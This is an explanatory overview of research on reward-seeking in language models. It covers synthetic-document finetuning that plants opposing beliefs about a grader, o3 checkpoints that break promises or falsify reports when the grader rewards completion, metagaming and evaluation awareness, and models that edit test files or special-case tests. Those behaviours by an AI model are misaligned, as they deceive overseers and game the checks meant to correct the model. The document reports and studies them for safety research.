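Changing a model's beliefs about its grader could show whether it acts on them. A model that copies a leftover solution because it expects the copy to pass the tests should stop once it believes that its grader marks down copied code, while a model that copies out of habit should keep copying. Counting exploits can't separate these cases, since habits can produce the same exploits.

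This test requires researchers to change what a model believes about its grader without changing the rest of the model. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method for this in July 2026.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method relies on choices of coding style that make no difference to whether a program works. In the language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or with a longer for-loop. The researchers proceed as follows:

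1. They describe an imaginary world in which the automatic grader that scores a model's code prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
2. A language model expands this description into about 9,200 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. Half are about the grader and half are about users.
3. They use synthetic document finetuning to instill these beliefs in a copy of the model.
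4. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks, in prompts that mention neither preference, and count how often each copy writes comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

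where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. Different kinds of model should produce different gaps:

| What guides the model's style | First copy writes | Second copy writes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| What users want | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Its own habits | Its usual style | Its usual style | About zero |

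The documents describe only what graders and people prefer, never how an AI behaves, because the model might otherwise just imitate the behavior described.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop at them. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law that they expected to matter little.

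### Why the beliefs come in opposing pairs

In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference. The results were uninformative because behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that an EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions.

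A model whose only goal was to help users could learn that the grader rewards comprehensions, similarly infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The opposing preference blocks this inference, because users in the same documents want loops. It also rules out that the model writes comprehensions merely because it has just read a lot about them, since both copies read equally about both styles.

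To check that the method can identify whom a model is trying to please, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

The user-pleasing version did less well, still leaning slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader and training moved it toward users on all four sets. That is plausible, but it means a change in the gap is more informative than whether the gap is positive.

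### Stating the belief in the prompt

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but a capable model may notice the conflict between grader and user, suspect a test, and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one example, GPT-5.5 chose the users' style for this reason, so it was still trying to satisfy whoever was judging it even though it appeared loyal to users.

Højmark and colleagues tried this version on an early and a late checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 training. Both shifted toward the grader's stated preference, but the late checkpoint's shift was no larger, and in many comparisons it was smaller. The researchers had to tell the models to think about each party's preferences, because otherwise the models often ignored them. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which would reduce its shift whatever its motives.

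These are good reasons to distrust the prompt version. But the researchers also distrusted it partly because it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking they expected. The evidence for an increase therefore comes mainly from the fine-tuning version, which gave reliable results only after they extensively revised its documents and training recipe.

Fine-tuning has a similar weakness if the model recognizes the new beliefs as planted. A search of about 80,000 outputs found only one in which a model considered whether its belief about the grader might be a red herring. The search would have missed any doubts the models didn't express.

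### Results during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, taken during the reinforcement learning that developed its capabilities and before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, all three style choices and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involve a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but here the researchers scored only the code's style.

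On average, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The pairs without a grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had become more responsive to whatever the documents described, those pairs should have changed about as much.

The increase was clear on short Python problems but weak on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks combined with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why the results varied by task, though they suggest that models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

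They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one world, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. As in the sold-out flight test, an honest model can't complete the task. To get administrator rights, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

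| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion instead of honesty multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

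The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about as often before the fine-tuning. The striking result is therefore that the rate fell to 9%, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. The model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it otherwise.

### Did the model weigh both preferences?

In one output from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, so it made the promise and broke it. This is the clearest kind of evidence for reward-seeking, because the model considered both the leadership's preference and the grader's, and chose the grader's. The researchers picked the example to illustrate the behavior, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

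Most of the models' outputs didn't mention the documents' claims. Those that did almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. In another published example, the late checkpoint's output mentioned that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership prefers double ones.

This weakens the contrast, because a model that recalls only the grader's preference may still assume that everyone else shares it. The checkpoints usually identified the other party's preference correctly when asked directly, but they may not have recalled it while writing code.

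Late checkpoints also recalled the documents more often. On the ten sets with moral conflicts, the share of the longest stretches of reasoning that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only outputs that recalled a preference correctly, and the grader gap still grew. But this check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on any of those ten sets. It also included outputs that recalled only one party's preference, so it doesn't rule out better recall as an explanation for the growing gap.

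The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the late checkpoint acts on beliefs about its grader than that it knowingly sides with the grader against its developers. Training may also have strengthened the checkpoint's tendency to think of the grader first.

Several simpler explanations fit less well. The increase remained when the researchers compared outputs with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they measured the gap in plain percentages. Early and late checkpoints also rated the documents about equally realistic. Another possible explanation is that late checkpoints reason more about software quality, which they could associate more closely with graders than with company leaders. The researchers have not tested this, but they suggest doing so by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

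### A model trained to exploit tests

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests, comparing each with its original version on short Python tasks. The average gap in the use of comprehensions across the three opponents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS-120b more strongly.

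The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. A habit of editing test files would not lead a model to write comprehensions, so the larger gap is evidence of something broader than that habit. The gap is also compatible with the earlier finding that GPT-OSS-120b seldom searched for unfamiliar flaws after training on many exploits, because here the model could learn what the grader rewards from the documents instead of having to discover it.

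The fine-tuning seems to have changed more than beliefs, however. Redwood's GPT-OSS-120b had learned to edit the test files, but after the fine-tuning it did so only 2% of the time, no more than the original model. Yet 39% of the time it still passed a test that no honest solution could satisfy, compared with 16% for the original, mostly by writing code that treats that test as a special case. The researchers didn't broadly check for other side effects, so the exact size of the gap may not be reliable.

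### Reasoning about graders during training

Researchers can also look for reasoning about graders in what a model writes before it answers. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how such reasoning changed during the same o3 training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story in the prompt. For example, a model asked to fix a bug is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

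During training, metagaming increased in both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of outputs in which the model recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tasks. The model also began to search its files for a grader. In one environment, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

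In one experiment, researchers told the model in its prompt that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this reasoning were just a reflex triggered by the word "evaluation", it should have appeared in both versions.

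More reasoning about graders didn't always change what the model did. In a test where the model could hide its desire for power from a safety board, it considered a growing range of ideas about what was being rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it had started. The reasoning was often so convoluted that Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell from it why the model acted that way.

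Later safety training had inconsistent effects. In the test with regulatory reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of outputs between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop could mean that the model acquired better motives, or only that it stopped writing these thoughts down.

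### Signs inside the network

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, looks for thoughts about graders that the model doesn't write down. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which translate a network's internal activity into text. They sampled 50 points in each coding transcript and had Claude judge whether the translations indicated awareness of a grader.

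They distinguished nominal awareness, where the model merely represents that someone will grade its work, from exploitative awareness, where it considers how its actions will look to the grader. Nominal awareness was more common. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in environments that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for "grader hacking", meaning exploitation of AI judges. Both kinds increased during training in those environments, but nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases.

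One transcript closely matches the running example's leftover solution. A coding agent found a finished solution in the project's version history and used it. In its visible reasoning, it justified a choice on the grounds that it matched the reference and gave a reasonably short name. The translation of its internal activity described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just an attempt to match the grader. Such translations can be wrong, so Anthropic also compared the activity with patterns produced by prompts about being graded, and the two measures broadly agreed.

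To test whether the awareness affected behavior, the researchers suppressed those patterns while the model worked in high-risk environments. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for its behavior also fell. The researchers saw little change in the content of its solutions, though they didn't measure this.

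This experiment addresses a different question from the one with opposing beliefs. It shows that internal signs of grader awareness affect how the model presents its work, but not whether the model would change its presentation if it believed the grader disliked these habits. Anthropic also didn't test whether strengthening this awareness would lead to more exploits. The measurements come from a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways.

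### A motive, a habit or mere awareness

The mildest reading is that models learn to notice graders without trying to satisfy them. This fits the many cases in which Claude's awareness was only nominal, and those in which o3 reasoned more about oversight but didn't act differently. It doesn't fit the late o3 checkpoint in the promise test, because changing the grader's preference should not have made such a difference if the model had merely noticed the grader.

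Another interpretation is that training produces habits that appear when a task looks like a test. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". It accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but argues that much of their annoying behavior in ordinary use is reflexive. For example, a model pursuing a user's approval would stop exaggerating its success once it knew the user disliked this, but users can easily get Claude Opus to acknowledge the dislike and can hardly get it to stop.

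Schoen replied in the comments that models exploit graders fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that evidence from several models contradicts the essay. The essay's author agreed that models often do this but considered it consistent with the main argument. The disagreement is partly about how strong the essay's claim is. Schoen found it reasonable to say that reward-seeking probably depends on context and is weaker in deployment.

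Anthropic's measurements give some support to both sides. Grader awareness was low in transcripts from the company's own use of the model, so it depends on context. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became much less common while awareness fell only modestly. So something besides grader awareness must also trigger the habits, as one would expect if they were local.

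A commenter on the essay suggested that the same general motive to seek reward could produce different behavior in different settings. When a grader is simple, a model can guess what earns reward and exploit it. When the grading is complex and the request realistic, guessing is harder, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. If so, good behavior in everyday use doesn't show that the model lacks this motive.

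The strongest evidence for a general motive is that the late o3 checkpoint followed the grader's preferences in both coding style and honesty, which a model has no obvious reason to connect. But nearly all the tasks were short programming problems that resemble training, so the motive may apply only in test-like situations. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with ordinary requests, such as advice or help with a letter. A positive result still wouldn't distinguish reward-seeking from other general motives, such as seeking influence.

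The o3 results also don't show how a released model behaves. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from its capability training, and a commenter attributed this to the safety training between those checkpoints and release. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent Codex and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures exclude any metagaming the models didn't write down.

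### Did the variety of exploits cause it?

None of these experiments varied how many different exploits training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, which is close to the argument for one general rule. But their evidence comes from a single training run, where the late checkpoint had more training than the early one. They had no comparison run with less varied tasks or fewer flawed graders.

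Two details suggest a wide variety of exploits may not be necessary. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in o3's training environments while reasoning about graders increased. Accurate graders may have been enough to strengthen this reasoning, since working out what the tests check also helps a model write correct code. Editing the test files is the only exploit that Højmark and colleagues describe from the training of Redwood's two models, yet the average gap in GPT-OSS-120b more than doubled.

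Neither detail rules out the possibility that rewarding many different exploits might produce reward-seeking sooner or extend it to more kinds of task. Researchers could test this by also measuring the grader gap in the experiment described earlier, which would train copies of one model on different numbers of exploits.
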